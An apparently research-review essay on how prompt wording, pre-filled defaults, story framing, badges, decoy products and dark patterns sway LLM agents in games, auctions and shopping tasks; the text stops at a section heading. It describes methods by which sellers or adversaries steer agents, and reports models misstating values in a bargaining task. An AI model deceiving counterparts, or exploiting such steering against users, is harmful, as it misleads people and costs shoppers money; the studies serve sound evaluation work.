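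Changing the wording could move a model from almost always choosing the default to never choosing it. Llama 3.3 chose a pre-filled 18 with a probability of at least 99% under three of the wordings and 0% under the fourth, which said to select any number. Llama's choices also depended on which number was pre-filled, in a way that GPT-5.1's did not. Llama almost never chose a pre-filled 26 under any wording, while GPT-5.1 chose it at least 92% of the time under all four.

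### How much of the pull is arithmetic?

Defaults had less net pull when the agent had only three options (0, 15 and 30) instead of 31. Montero-Porras and colleagues suggest that each of the three options already has a stronger justification, so a default changes the model's choice less. Part of the difference follows from the definition of net pull. Without a default, the probabilities of the three options average one third, so their average net pull cannot exceed two thirds. With 31 options, the limit is about 0.97.

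A similar limit affects the comparison between defaults that agree with a model's first inclination and those that conflict with it. With 31 options and the "pre-selected" wording, the average net pull in the resource game was 0.58 for conflicting defaults and 0.25 for agreeing ones. In the public-good game, the averages were 0.50 and 0.25. A model that already gives a value a 70% chance has only 30 percentage points left to add, so an agreeing default will usually produce a smaller number even if it is just as persuasive. The gap therefore does not by itself show that models are especially ready to abandon their own judgement.

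The label "agreement" also means less than it suggests, because it went to whichever tested default the model was most likely to choose beforehand, even if the model rarely chose it. For GPT-5.4 in the resource game, that default was 30 and its net pull was 0.95, so the model must have given 30 at most a 5% chance beforehand. Dividing each net pull by the room available for an increase would make the comparison fairer. The results do still show that defaults can move models to numbers they would otherwise hardly ever choose.

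The models responded more than people to the low, cooperative default and less to the high, greedy one, so the comparison is less one-sided than in the basket game. In the first round of the 2025 experiment, people took 14.4 tokens on average without a default, 12.9 when the screen showed 11 and 19.8 when it showed 23. The low default therefore lowered people's average by 1.5 tokens and the models' by 5.5, while the high default raised people's average by 5.4 and the models' by 3.3. The comparison is imperfect because people saw only the number, without any of the four sentences about it.

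For people, the effect also wore off. They played ten rounds and saw the default in the first five. By round four, the low default no longer made a significant difference, and after the defaults disappeared, all the groups took similar amounts. People could see what the others had taken and what they themselves had earned. The agents' tests involved only a single choice, so they don't show whether agents would learn in the same way, but an agent that keeps no memory between errands could not learn from earlier ones.

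### Does susceptibility belong to the model or to the wording?

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording, and not the identity of the model, is the primary determinant of how strongly a default pulls. Their own averages give a more mixed picture. For each model, this table shows the lowest and highest average net pull across the four wordings:

| Model | Shared resource | Public good |
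|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 to 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 to 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.43 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 to 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.00 to 0.90 | 0.12 to 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.49 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

An analysis of variance splits the differences among such averages into a part due to the model, a part due to the wording, and a remainder due to particular combinations of the two, along with noise. These shares are roughly 38%, 33% and 29% for the resource game, and 61%, 11% and 28% for the public-good game. So the model mattered at least as much as the wording in the first game and far more in the second. The shares are rough because they would change with a different set of models or sentences, and because the averages leave out some cases in which a request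 failed or the researchers could not recover enough of the probabilities.

Some models responded consistently to defaults within these tests. Regardless of how the prompt described the defaults, GPT-5.4 Mini followed them in both games and Gemma ignored them in the public-good game. A single susceptibility score would mean very little for Qwen. Even the more consistent models can behave differently in another game, as Gemma did when the task changed from giving to taking.

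Susceptibility therefore depends on the model, the wording and the task together. This matters most when an adversary chooses the wording. In the resource game, the "pre-selected" sentence had a net pull of 0.27 on Qwen, the lowest of the seven models, and 0.63 on GPT-5.4, the second highest. If the adversary can use whichever of the four sentences works best on each model, Qwen's figure rises to 0.90 while GPT-5.4's stays at 0.63. Testing only the "pre-selected" sentence could therefore lead a buyer to choose Qwen for its resistance to defaults, even though it is one of the easier models to steer when the adversary can vary the wording.

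## Do agents respond to the payoffs or to the words around them?

Montero-Porras and colleagues changed a sentence about a single number. Researchers can also change the whole story around a game while keeping its payoffs, then change only the payoffs. An agent that follows only the payoffs should change its choice only when the payoffs change.

The usual game for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, the first number in each cell is the row player's points:

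| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20, 20 | 0, 28 |
| Defect | 28, 0 | 8, 8 |

The game can be told as a business contest, in which two rival firms each share their research or keep it secret, or as a community project, in which two neighbours each help to clear a shared path or stay at home. In both stories, a player who cooperates loses 8 points, whatever the other does, and gives the other player 20. If the two choose at the same time and play only once, cooperating is a dominated choice for a player who only wants points, although both score higher when both cooperate than when neither does. Because the payoffs are the same in both stories, an agent that helps the neighbour but keeps its research secret from the rival firm is responding to the story.

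The payoff change should alter which choice is best. Raising the 28 to 40 makes defecting more tempting, but defecting was already the best choice, so an agent that ignored the change would have made no mistake. A bonus of 10 for cooperating is a better test, because cooperating then earns 30 rather than 28 if the other player cooperates, and 10 rather than 8 if the other player defects. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) uses variants that break the familiar dominance relations in this way, to separate reasoning from memorised patterns.

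### Same payoffs, different story

The payoffs in the table come from Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played ten rounds, and in each round one player moved first and the other saw the move before replying. The instructions described the players as being together in an experiment, as having a joint enemy or as competing against each other. These are the percentages of cooperative choices:

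| Story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together (neutral) | 97.0 | 99.5 | 74.3 |
| Joint enemy | 86.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Competition | 76.6 | 41.2 | 57.3 |

The word "competing" lowered GPT-4's cooperation by 58 points and people's by 17. The gap may overstate how much more GPT-4 reacted to the word itself, because the human figures come from an earlier single-round experiment, while the models' figures are averages over ten rounds, in which one defection can provoke others. When GPT-4 played with people instead, the stories made much less difference, and the one about a joint enemy produced the most cooperation.

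Engel and colleagues did not tell the models to maximise their points, because they wanted to see what the models would do without that instruction. GPT-4 may therefore have used the story to infer what goal it was supposed to pursue. A shopping or bargaining agent normally gets its goal from its principal, so it should have less need to guess.

Giving a model a goal does not guarantee that it will play sensibly, though. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma in neutral words, with options called L and R, and then tested versions with one sentence added. When that sentence told the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. This strategy scores poorly against a partner who reciprocates, because in the basic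 game mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earned 1. The sentence seems to have acted as a cue to play tough.

*Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested what happens when the story an agent is given conflicts with the advice it gets. A Manifund funding request for the extended version, *support for research on presenting full paper at aamas 2026*, lists the prisoner's dilemma and public-good games among its settings. The workshop paper found that cooperative influence shifted cooperation by up to 34% in competitive contexts, while competitive influence shifted it by no more than 2% in cooperative contexts. These are the largest shifts in exploratory experiments, so typical ones may be smaller.

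If the asymmetry holds up, it helps an adversary who wants generosity from an agent in a business deal, where talk of partnership might work. Competitive language can still change models' behavior in other settings. In Pal and colleagues' neutral game, which had no cooperative story to overcome, an instruction to exploit the other player made all five models defect, and only two hesitated on the opening move.

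Stating payoffs as numbers can itself change what agents choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Averaged over 14 models, the share of choices that fitted a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that were best for the group fell by 10.6. The numbers also add information, since a story without them leaves the agent to guess the stakes, so this is not a pure framing effect. Still, the result suggests that tests with payoff tables may make agents look more self-interested than they would be when reading ordinary prose.

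### Gains and losses in an auction

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent may care about the other player, so cooperation is not clearly an error. Second-price auctions give a clearer benchmark. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them.

Suppose an item is worth $30 to an agent. If the highest rival bid is $25, the agent pays $25 whether it bids $28 or $30, so bidding less saves nothing. If the highest rival bid is $29, a bid of $28 loses an item the agent could have had for $29. Bidding $34 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $30 and $34, and then the agent pays more than the item is worth. No other bid can do better than $30, whatever the agent believes about its rivals, so the gap between an agent's bid and the item's value to it measures the error.

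Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and described the same payoffs in several ways:

| Description of the payoffs | Average distance from the truthful bid |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.13 |
| Gains only | $3.06 |
| Comparison of buying and selling prices | $2.46 |
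| Separate gains and losses | $3.68 |
| Losses from a starting sum | $3.73 |
| Payment out of an endowment | $4.00 |

A starting sum adds the same amount to every outcome, so it doesn't change the best bid. Three of the five descriptions made bids worse on average, but none of the changes remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison of buying and selling prices seemed to improve bids, but it worsened rankings the most in a second task, where students rank schools under rules that make an honest ranking best. In that task, it raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to about 12.6%.

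The auction errors also lose less money than their size suggests, because underbidding matters only when a rival's bid falls between the bidder's bid and its value. For a bidder with a value of $25 and two truthful rivals, underbidding by $4.00 instead of $3.13 raises the average loss from about 9 cents to about 14 cents.

Four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were on average within 3 cents of the truthful bid. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the payment rule without changing it, calling the highest rival bid the agent's "price to win". Other rewordings had helped older models, but this one raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In many of its written plans, the model correctly solved a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids and a bidder facing two rivals should offer two-thirds of its value. For a bidder with a value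 of $25 and truthful rivals, that mistake lowers an expected profit of $2.08 by about 54 cents. The rewording did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini.

### Same story, different payoffs

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions fixed, varied the points, and compared GPT-4o with 112 people from an earlier experiment. In one sequential prisoner's dilemma, after the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate and earn 45 points or defect and earn 90. People cooperated 15% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. In another version, cooperating earned 75 and defecting earned 80, so a second player who cooperated gave up 5 points instead of 45. The cooperation rate rose to 50% for people and 98% for GPT-4o.

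GPT-4o's choices also fitted poorly with its own stated beliefs. In the version where mutual cooperation earned 45 points and defecting against a cooperator earned 90, cooperating against a defector earned 10 and mutual defection earned 15. GPT-4o put the chance that the other player would cooperate at 63% if it opened with cooperation and 32% if it opened with defection. On those beliefs, opening with cooperation earns about 32 points on average and opening with defection earns 39, yet GPT-4o opened with cooperation 94% of the time.

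OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated, except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues call this behaviour incentive-sensitive. It fits self-interest, but a model that defected regardless of the payoffs would produce much the same results, because a self-interested second mover should defect in every version of the dilemma they used. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding a bonus that made cooperation the more profitable choice.

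Changing the hypothetical cash value of a point made no difference to GPT-4o's choices, even at $5,000 a point. This is less clearly a failing, since multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount does not change the best choice. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) found that both the scale of the payoffs and the language of the prompt affected cooperation in a repeated dilemma.

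Pal and colleagues varied how many points a player gave up by cooperating, from 0 to 10, while the other player always gained 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the sacrifice grew and came close to always defecting at the top of the range. GPT-4o and Gemini became less forgiving. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same forgiving strategy even when it gave up 9 points to give the other player 10. So some models respond to payoffs when the wording is neutral, but the response depends heavily on the set-up, since GPT-4o responded to payoffs here and was nearly indifferent to them in Lu and colleagues' games.

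Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, compared the effects of incentives and instructions on six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They measured how often agents mislead others, which is little evidence of how easily others mislead them, but does show what changes their behaviour. In their bargaining task, two players divide 100 tokens in proportion to the values they state. If the true values are 1 and 99, the low-value player gets 1 token by being honest and 50 by also claiming 99. Some versions subtracted 80 or 250 points for a misstatement. With the 250-point penalty, a player who lies always ends up worse off, because the whole prize is only 100.

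The size of this penalty affected lying about twice as strongly as the instructions did. On a poster at an ICML 2026 workshop, Zaman and colleagues go further and call verbal incentives "inert". They report that restating an objective had an effect 2.3 to 18 times smaller than changing the reward calculation. Their paper supports a narrower claim, because they tested the penalty in the bargaining task and the restated objectives in other tasks, and they warn against comparing effect sizes across tasks. Researchers would have to test both kinds of incentive in the same game to isolate the difference.

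The instructions also strongly affected whether the models lied. In the bargaining task, none of the six models lied when the instructions banned misrepresentation, but they lied in 30 to 59% of cases when the instructions permitted it. Llama 3.3 barely reacted to the penalties.

### When the story is evidence

An agent can have good reasons to respond to the story. Rival firms probably cooperate less than neighbours do, so the story helps an agent predict what the other player will do. The agent may also be able to infer something about what the principal wants, since someone who sends an agent to a community project may care how the neighbours fare.

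When both players choose at once and play a single round, expectations about the other player can't justify a change in behavior, because cooperating earns 8 fewer points whatever the other player does. They can in Engel and colleagues' sequential version. A first mover who expects the other player to answer defection with defection will get 8 points by defecting and has a chance of 20 by cooperating, so cooperating earns more on average if that chance exceeds 40%. If the word "competing" lowers a sensible estimate of the chance from 60% to 30%, the agent should switch to defecting. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 reasoned this way in a story about two chief executives, cooperating on the grounds that an equally clever counterpart would see that both would gain.

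The situation is different when a model plays against a copy of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a model facing a copy with the same weights and prompt, so both are equally likely to cooperate. Some decision theorists would cooperate in this case because their own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, the model should defect. The machine pairs in Engel and colleagues' study were also copies, but the instructions referred only to "another participant".

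This defence doesn't explain all the evidence. Pal and colleagues told models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Nobody could retaliate after the last round, so defecting in it earned more whatever the other player did, yet only GPT-5 defected. Lu and colleagues' second movers already knew what the other player had done. The models may have cared about the other player's points, but a mistaken forecast can't explain their choices. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, where forecasts are irrelevant, asking the older models to think about what rivals would do raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

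Even when a story is generally good evidence, an agent has to consider who wrote it. Neighbours who call their work a community project are often telling the truth about how they will behave. But a supplier who gains 20 points if the agent cooperates can use the same words without losing any points, and then defect.

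## What moves a shopping agent from one product to another?

Most shops show an agent ratings, prices and labels. Cherep and colleagues measure how much each of these affects what the agent buys, using ABxLab, software that they place between the shopping site and the agent.

A trial starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to put the best product in the basket. In some trials, ABxLab adds a line under one product's name before the agent sees the page. The agent makes notes for itself and takes one action at a time, such as scrolling, switching tabs or clicking a button, until it puts something in the basket or reaches its limit of ten actions. ABxLab records which product, if any, the agent chose.

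Both products always belong to the same category. In ordinary pairs, their ratings differ by no more than 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive product costs at most 50% more. The researchers wrote ten cues, two each for expert authority, popularity, scarcity, drawbacks and special offers. They tested each cue on 50 pairs in three versions (no cue, a cue on the first product, a cue on the second), which makes 1,500 trials per model. Seventeen models completed these trials with ordinary pairs, then with new pairs that had equal ratings, and then with the same new pairs after ABxLab had also made their prices equal. That makes 76,500 trials, and smaller experiments brought the total above 80,000.

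### Ratings, prices, cues and order

This table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent chose a product. The middle model is the median of the 17.

| Feature | Pairs | Lowest model | Middle model | Highest model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | Ordinary | 2.9 | 48.8 | 81.2 | 5.0 |
| Lower price | Ordinary | −0.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 9.4 |
| Lower price | Equal ratings | −6.4 | 53.1 | 93.2 | – |
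| Cue in its favour | Ordinary | −4.0 | 8.8 | 37.2 | 9.9 |
| Cue in its favour | Equal ratings | −8.0 | 20.7 | 44.4 | – |
| Cue in its favour | Equal ratings and prices | −5.7 | 38.5 | 62.1 | – |
| Seen first | Ordinary | −35.4 | 2.2 | 88.8 | 4.0 |
| Seen first | Equal ratings and prices | −50.5 | −23.5 | 92.7 | – |

Cherep and colleagues suggest that most agents follow a hierarchy. They compare ratings first, then price if the ratings don't decide it, and only then consider cues and product order. GPT-5 fits this well. When ratings were equal, being cheaper gave a product an advantage of 75.5 points, while a cue gave it 21.7. When ABxLab made the prices in those same pairs equal, the cue's advantage rose to 53.3 points. Some of that rise is harmless tie-breaking, but it also means that any figure for a cue's strength needs to be reported along with the other differences between the products.

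Product order also matters more when ratings and prices are equal. With ordinary pairs, only four models had a significant preference for the first or second product they saw. With equal ratings and prices, 13 did, and 12 of those favoured the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product rose from 2 points to 47.

The size of an advantage mattered surprisingly little. In a separate test, once a product was clearly cheaper than its rival, further price cuts led to few extra purchases. An agent that works this way might reject a kettle rated 84% in favor of one that is rated 86% and costs 50% more, which few shoppers would want.

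Ratings can also be based on very few reviews. In one trial that the paper reproduces, a headset's 70% rating came from two reviews, so a single perfect review would have raised it to 80%. That 10-point increase equals the largest rating gap allowed in the ordinary pairs.

The strongest cue in every condition was being named the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A "buy 1 get 1 free" offer came second and the best-seller label third. With equal ratings and prices, the free second item added 58 points for consumables such as cheese and deodorant, where a spare is useful, and 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors and virtual-reality headsets. Agents seem to have counted a spare headset at close to full value, even though shoppers had asked for only one.

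### How much can the human comparison bear?

In Cherep and colleagues' study, nine of the 17 models shifted less than people did in response to cues on ordinary pairs, the only pairs that people saw. The other eight shifted more than people did, some of them three times as much, and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted the most. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured.

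The gap for ratings is much wider, about 49 points compared with 5, but it is harder to call a failing because someone who asks for the best product may well want the higher-rated one.

The human averages also hide differences in taste. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the measured price effect would be zero even though price had decided every purchase. Repeated runs of a single model have roughly the same preferences, so those preferences don't cancel out in the average. This makes agents more predictable than a crowd of shoppers, which is valuable to a seller. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether any one shopper would have resisted the label.

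Only one of the four human effects, the one for cues, was statistically significant, and the Wirecutter label seems to account for most of it. The price effect of 9.4 points was not significant, and the data are compatible with no effect or with one nearly twice as large. Cherep and colleagues also cite work on choices between two items that found an advantage of around 30% for the first item, so the 4-point advantage found here may not carry over to other settings. These human estimates are too uncertain to support the paper's general claim that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as humans.

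A better comparison would use choices with a wrong answer. In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered such a trial in April. It gives 200 people and several AI models the same pairs of lotteries, with one dominated lottery in each pair, and applies marketing techniques such as highlighting to half of the pairs. People's choices affect what they earn.

### What happens when the shopper states a preference?

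Cherep and colleagues had so far told the agents only to buy the best product, but they then gave six models a sentence about the user as well. When it said she didn't trust expert recommendations, the cues lost nearly all their effect and occasionally backfired. When it said she valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the cue almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. A sentence about a tight budget made price similarly dominant.

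One sentence can therefore protect a shopper from labels, but its effect is closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. A shopper on a tight budget would probably still pay an extra dollar for a much better kettle, but an agent that has switched to choosing by price may not.

Sellers that know what their customers ask for can also add signs of those preferences to their product pages. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operated a graphical interface often took a default option, usually the first on the screen. When the prompt mentioned a value such as frugality, they tended to switch to a product that showed some sign of it. The sign could be only loosely related to the value. For example, some models treated a brand's durability as evidence of universalism, a concern for the welfare of people and nature in general.

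The same experiments found that agents took fewer steps when pages carried discount or best-seller badges. A shorter search isn't always worse, but an agent that stops when it sees the copper kettle's discount badge won't see the steel kettle on the next page.

### A shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent chooses a product from a screenshot, without scrolling or opening any product pages. Between trials, the researchers shuffle the positions, change prices, ratings and review counts, and attach badges at random. The badges mark a product as sponsored, low in stock, or an "Overall Pick", which is the platform's own endorsement.

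With so many things changing at once, the researchers need a choice model to separate them. It gives each product a score, *U*, which adds up contributions from its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus its general appeal. The chance that the agent picks product *i* is

e^*Uᵢ* / (e^*U₁* + e^*U₂* + … + e^*U₈*).

If a badge adds β to a product's score, it multiplies the odds of choosing that product by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a coefficient of 1.060, so it multiplied the odds by e^1.060, or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen starts with odds of 10/90, or 0.111. The badge raises them to 0.321, a chance of 24.3%. The same badge would raise a product from 50% to 74%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge multiplied the odds by 6.67, enough to raise a product from 10% to 42.6%.

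A sponsored badge reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers who pay for sponsorship usually get a better position as well, so advertising doesn't necessarily reduce sales.

We can also express a badge's effect as a price increase. Price enters the score as a logarithm, with a coefficient of −1.623 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could multiply its price by e^(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, and still score as well as it did without the badge. A $30 kettle could sell for about $58 without losing any customers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the price could rise by 138%. I would treat such large increases as extrapolation, since they assume the formula holds far from a product's usual price. A safer conclusion is that these agents give a great deal of weight to the platform's decision about who gets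 the badge.

Position also had a large effect, but the best position depended on the model. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. Moving the product to the top left corner gave only about half that increase. GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third. Order still affected choices when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of data, and telling the agents to ignore order hardly reduced the effect.

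### Do newer models choose better?

In the simplest tests, shopping agents mostly choose the better product, though Claude Sonnet 3.5 usually did not. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, so any other choice was worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product in 64% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. Newer models did not always do better, however. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 higher, the same three models failed to choose it in 57%, 7% and 29% of trials, respectively.

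Position effects have not faded in the same way. The December 2025 revision of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that they remained strong and varied between model versions as well as providers, and that a model update could drastically change the products' market shares. A seller who pays for the top left corner may therefore find that it loses its value after an update, even if the shop and the product stay the same. The paper's poster, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports that platform endorsements still helped a product and sponsored tags still hurt it.

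How the agent is set up also matters. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a product's position affected which one the agent chose mainly at lower reasoning effort. Some models tended to pass over products in the middle of a list, and more effort reduced this tendency in all of those models. Wadi and Ma suggest that displayed attributes may come to matter more than placement, which would lead sellers to focus less on where a product appears and more on what its listing contains.

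### Adding a worse product

A shop can also change the agent's choice by adding a product that it doesn't expect to sell. Suppose it stocks a basic kettle and a deluxe one with a longer guarantee, then adds a third that costs more than the deluxe kettle and has a shorter guarantee:

| Kettle | Price | Guarantee | Sum of ranks before | Sum of ranks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $30 | 2 years | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
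| Deluxe | $45 | 5 years | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Decoy | $48 | 4 years | – | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The third kettle is a decoy. Buying it would be a dominated choice, because the deluxe kettle is better on both counts. The basic kettle doesn't dominate the decoy, because it has a shorter guarantee. The decoy effect, or attraction effect, occurs when adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it.

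The last two columns show one way this could happen. Suppose a shopper ranks the kettles on price and on guarantee, adds the two ranks, and picks the kettle with the lowest total. Without the decoy, the basic and deluxe kettles tie. The decoy ranks between them on guarantee, which moves the basic kettle down to third, so the deluxe kettle wins. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves more generally that combining ranks can reverse a choice even when the shopper considers the same attributes throughout.

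*Maximin Safety* (2015) describes an experiment that showed the decoy effect in people. When they could keep $6 or trade it for a good pen, 36% took the pen. Adding an ugly pen to the choices raised that share to 46%. A decoy can work even when it is unavailable, as long as people remember it from recently. A shop might get the same result by listing a worse kettle as sold out.

Language models can also show the decoy effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the standard human test, in which a control group chooses between two products and a treatment group chooses between the same two plus a decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. Adding an inferior candidate as a decoy made both models more likely to pick the candidate who dominated the decoy, even when the prompt warned them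 about the effect. Irrelevant details such as the decoy's gender made the bias stronger.

These were old models reading short descriptions, so the size of the effect in a current shopping agent is unknown. ABxLab's small test with three products per trial contained no deliberate decoys, but having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points across six models. This suggests that a decoy would have little effect unless the ratings are close.

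A decoy may also carry some information. An agent that knows nothing about guarantees could reasonably infer from the $48 kettle that $45 is a fair price for one with a five-year guarantee. But the shop chose the comparison and can stock the decoy solely to create that impression.

### What could a seller gain with true statements alone?

Allouah and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They ran 200 trials in each product category to find each product's market share, then picked one of the eight products at random. They gave a second model, acting for the seller, the page, the product's features and the current market shares. They told it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffled positions.

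The rewritten product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. For a seller that starts with a one-eighth share, that is 22% to 45% more sales from a few sentences. But the gains were uneven across the 24 tests, which covered eight product categories with three buying agents each. Six rewrites brought significant gains of 9 to 24 points, and the other 18 made no significant difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 at the usual 5% threshold.

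Each seller had only one attempt, and its rivals did not respond, as real rivals may. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, sellers on Etsy's forums were already debating how to write for AI, and Etsy became the first live platform to let people buy its products inside ChatGPT.

Some gains of this kind don't harm the shopper. If the old description left out that a kettle switches itself off, adding that fact helps the agent choose. But *CAVEAT* (2026) points out that regulators restrict some ways of presenting prices, such as comparing them with a reference price, because the overall impression can mislead even if every statement is accurate.

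Not every seller can make the strongest true statements, also because only one kettle can be Wirecutter's top pick and only the platform can award its own badge. But any seller can choose which facts to put first and which products to place beside its own. If those choices, without any false statements, moved five shoppers in a hundred from the $30 steel kettle to the $38 copper one, the shop would earn an extra $40 at the shoppers' expense.

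## What happens when the interface itself is built to mislead?

A shop controls both its product descriptions and the pages where the agent fills a basket, answers questions and pays. Those pages can contain dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users into choices they did not intend. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer-protection networks. The review found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined, and more than one on 67%.

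Researchers commonly sort dark patterns into five families. These are examples from the kettle shop:

| Family | Example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Accepting tracking cookies takes one click and refusing them takes four | The menu, because one option is harder to reach |
| Sneaking | The shop adds a $9 extended guarantee to the basket | The default |
| Interface interference | "Join our premium club" is a large blue button and "No thanks" is faint grey text | The menu, because one option is harder to notice |
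| Forced action | The checkout seems to require an account, although a small link allows guests to pay | The menu, because one option seems to be missing |
| Social engineering | A countdown claims that the price will rise in ten minutes, but it won't | The apparent payoff |

The match isn't exact. Sneaking changes the apparent payoff when a shop reveals a handling fee only on the last page, and a pre-ticked box is interface interference that works through the default. One pop-up can also belong to several families.

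### Six agents on four test sites

Ersoy and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off. In one task, the agent has to buy the best-reviewed water bottle from a shop that slips a warranty into the basket. The researchers count the agent as deceived if it checks out without removing the warranty.

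One study tested six web agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, with three runs of each. The dark patterns worked 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% to 72% across agents. Since the model was the same, the software around it, which controls what the model receives from a page and turns its output into clicks, evidently matters a great deal.

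The table shows how the runs ended, as percentages of each agent's total:

| Agent | Finished, deceived | Finished, not deceived | Failed, deceived | Failed, not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5 | 15.9 | 31.8 | 11.7 |
| BrowserUse | 46.2 | 13.6 | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| DoBrowser | 29.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 55.7 |
| WebArena | 5.0 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
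| Agent-E | 8.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 66.3 |

WebArena and Agent-E were seldom deceived, mostly because they seldom made much progress on their tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which one of the three weaker agents failed its task without being deceived. In most, the agent got stuck at a pop-up or gave up before it reached the trick.

That may not be the whole explanation. Even among the tasks they finished, the three weaker agents were deceived only 22 to 31% of the time, compared with 64 to 77% for the other three. The weaker agents may have finished mainly the tasks in which the trick was easy to bypass. Each of the six agents finished its task without being deceived, as its user would have wanted, in at most 22% of runs.

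Three of the agents also ran on two other models. Average susceptibility was 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o had both the highest rate of any agent-model pairing (with Skyvern) and the lowest (with Agent-E), so these averages are weak evidence about the models on their own.

Obstruction was the most effective family, at 52%, and sneaking was the least effective, at 34%. I wouldn't read much into this ranking, because the researchers counted patterns under several families, and a sneaked-in warranty can only work if the agent reaches the checkout.

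### Several patterns at once, and one pattern redesigned

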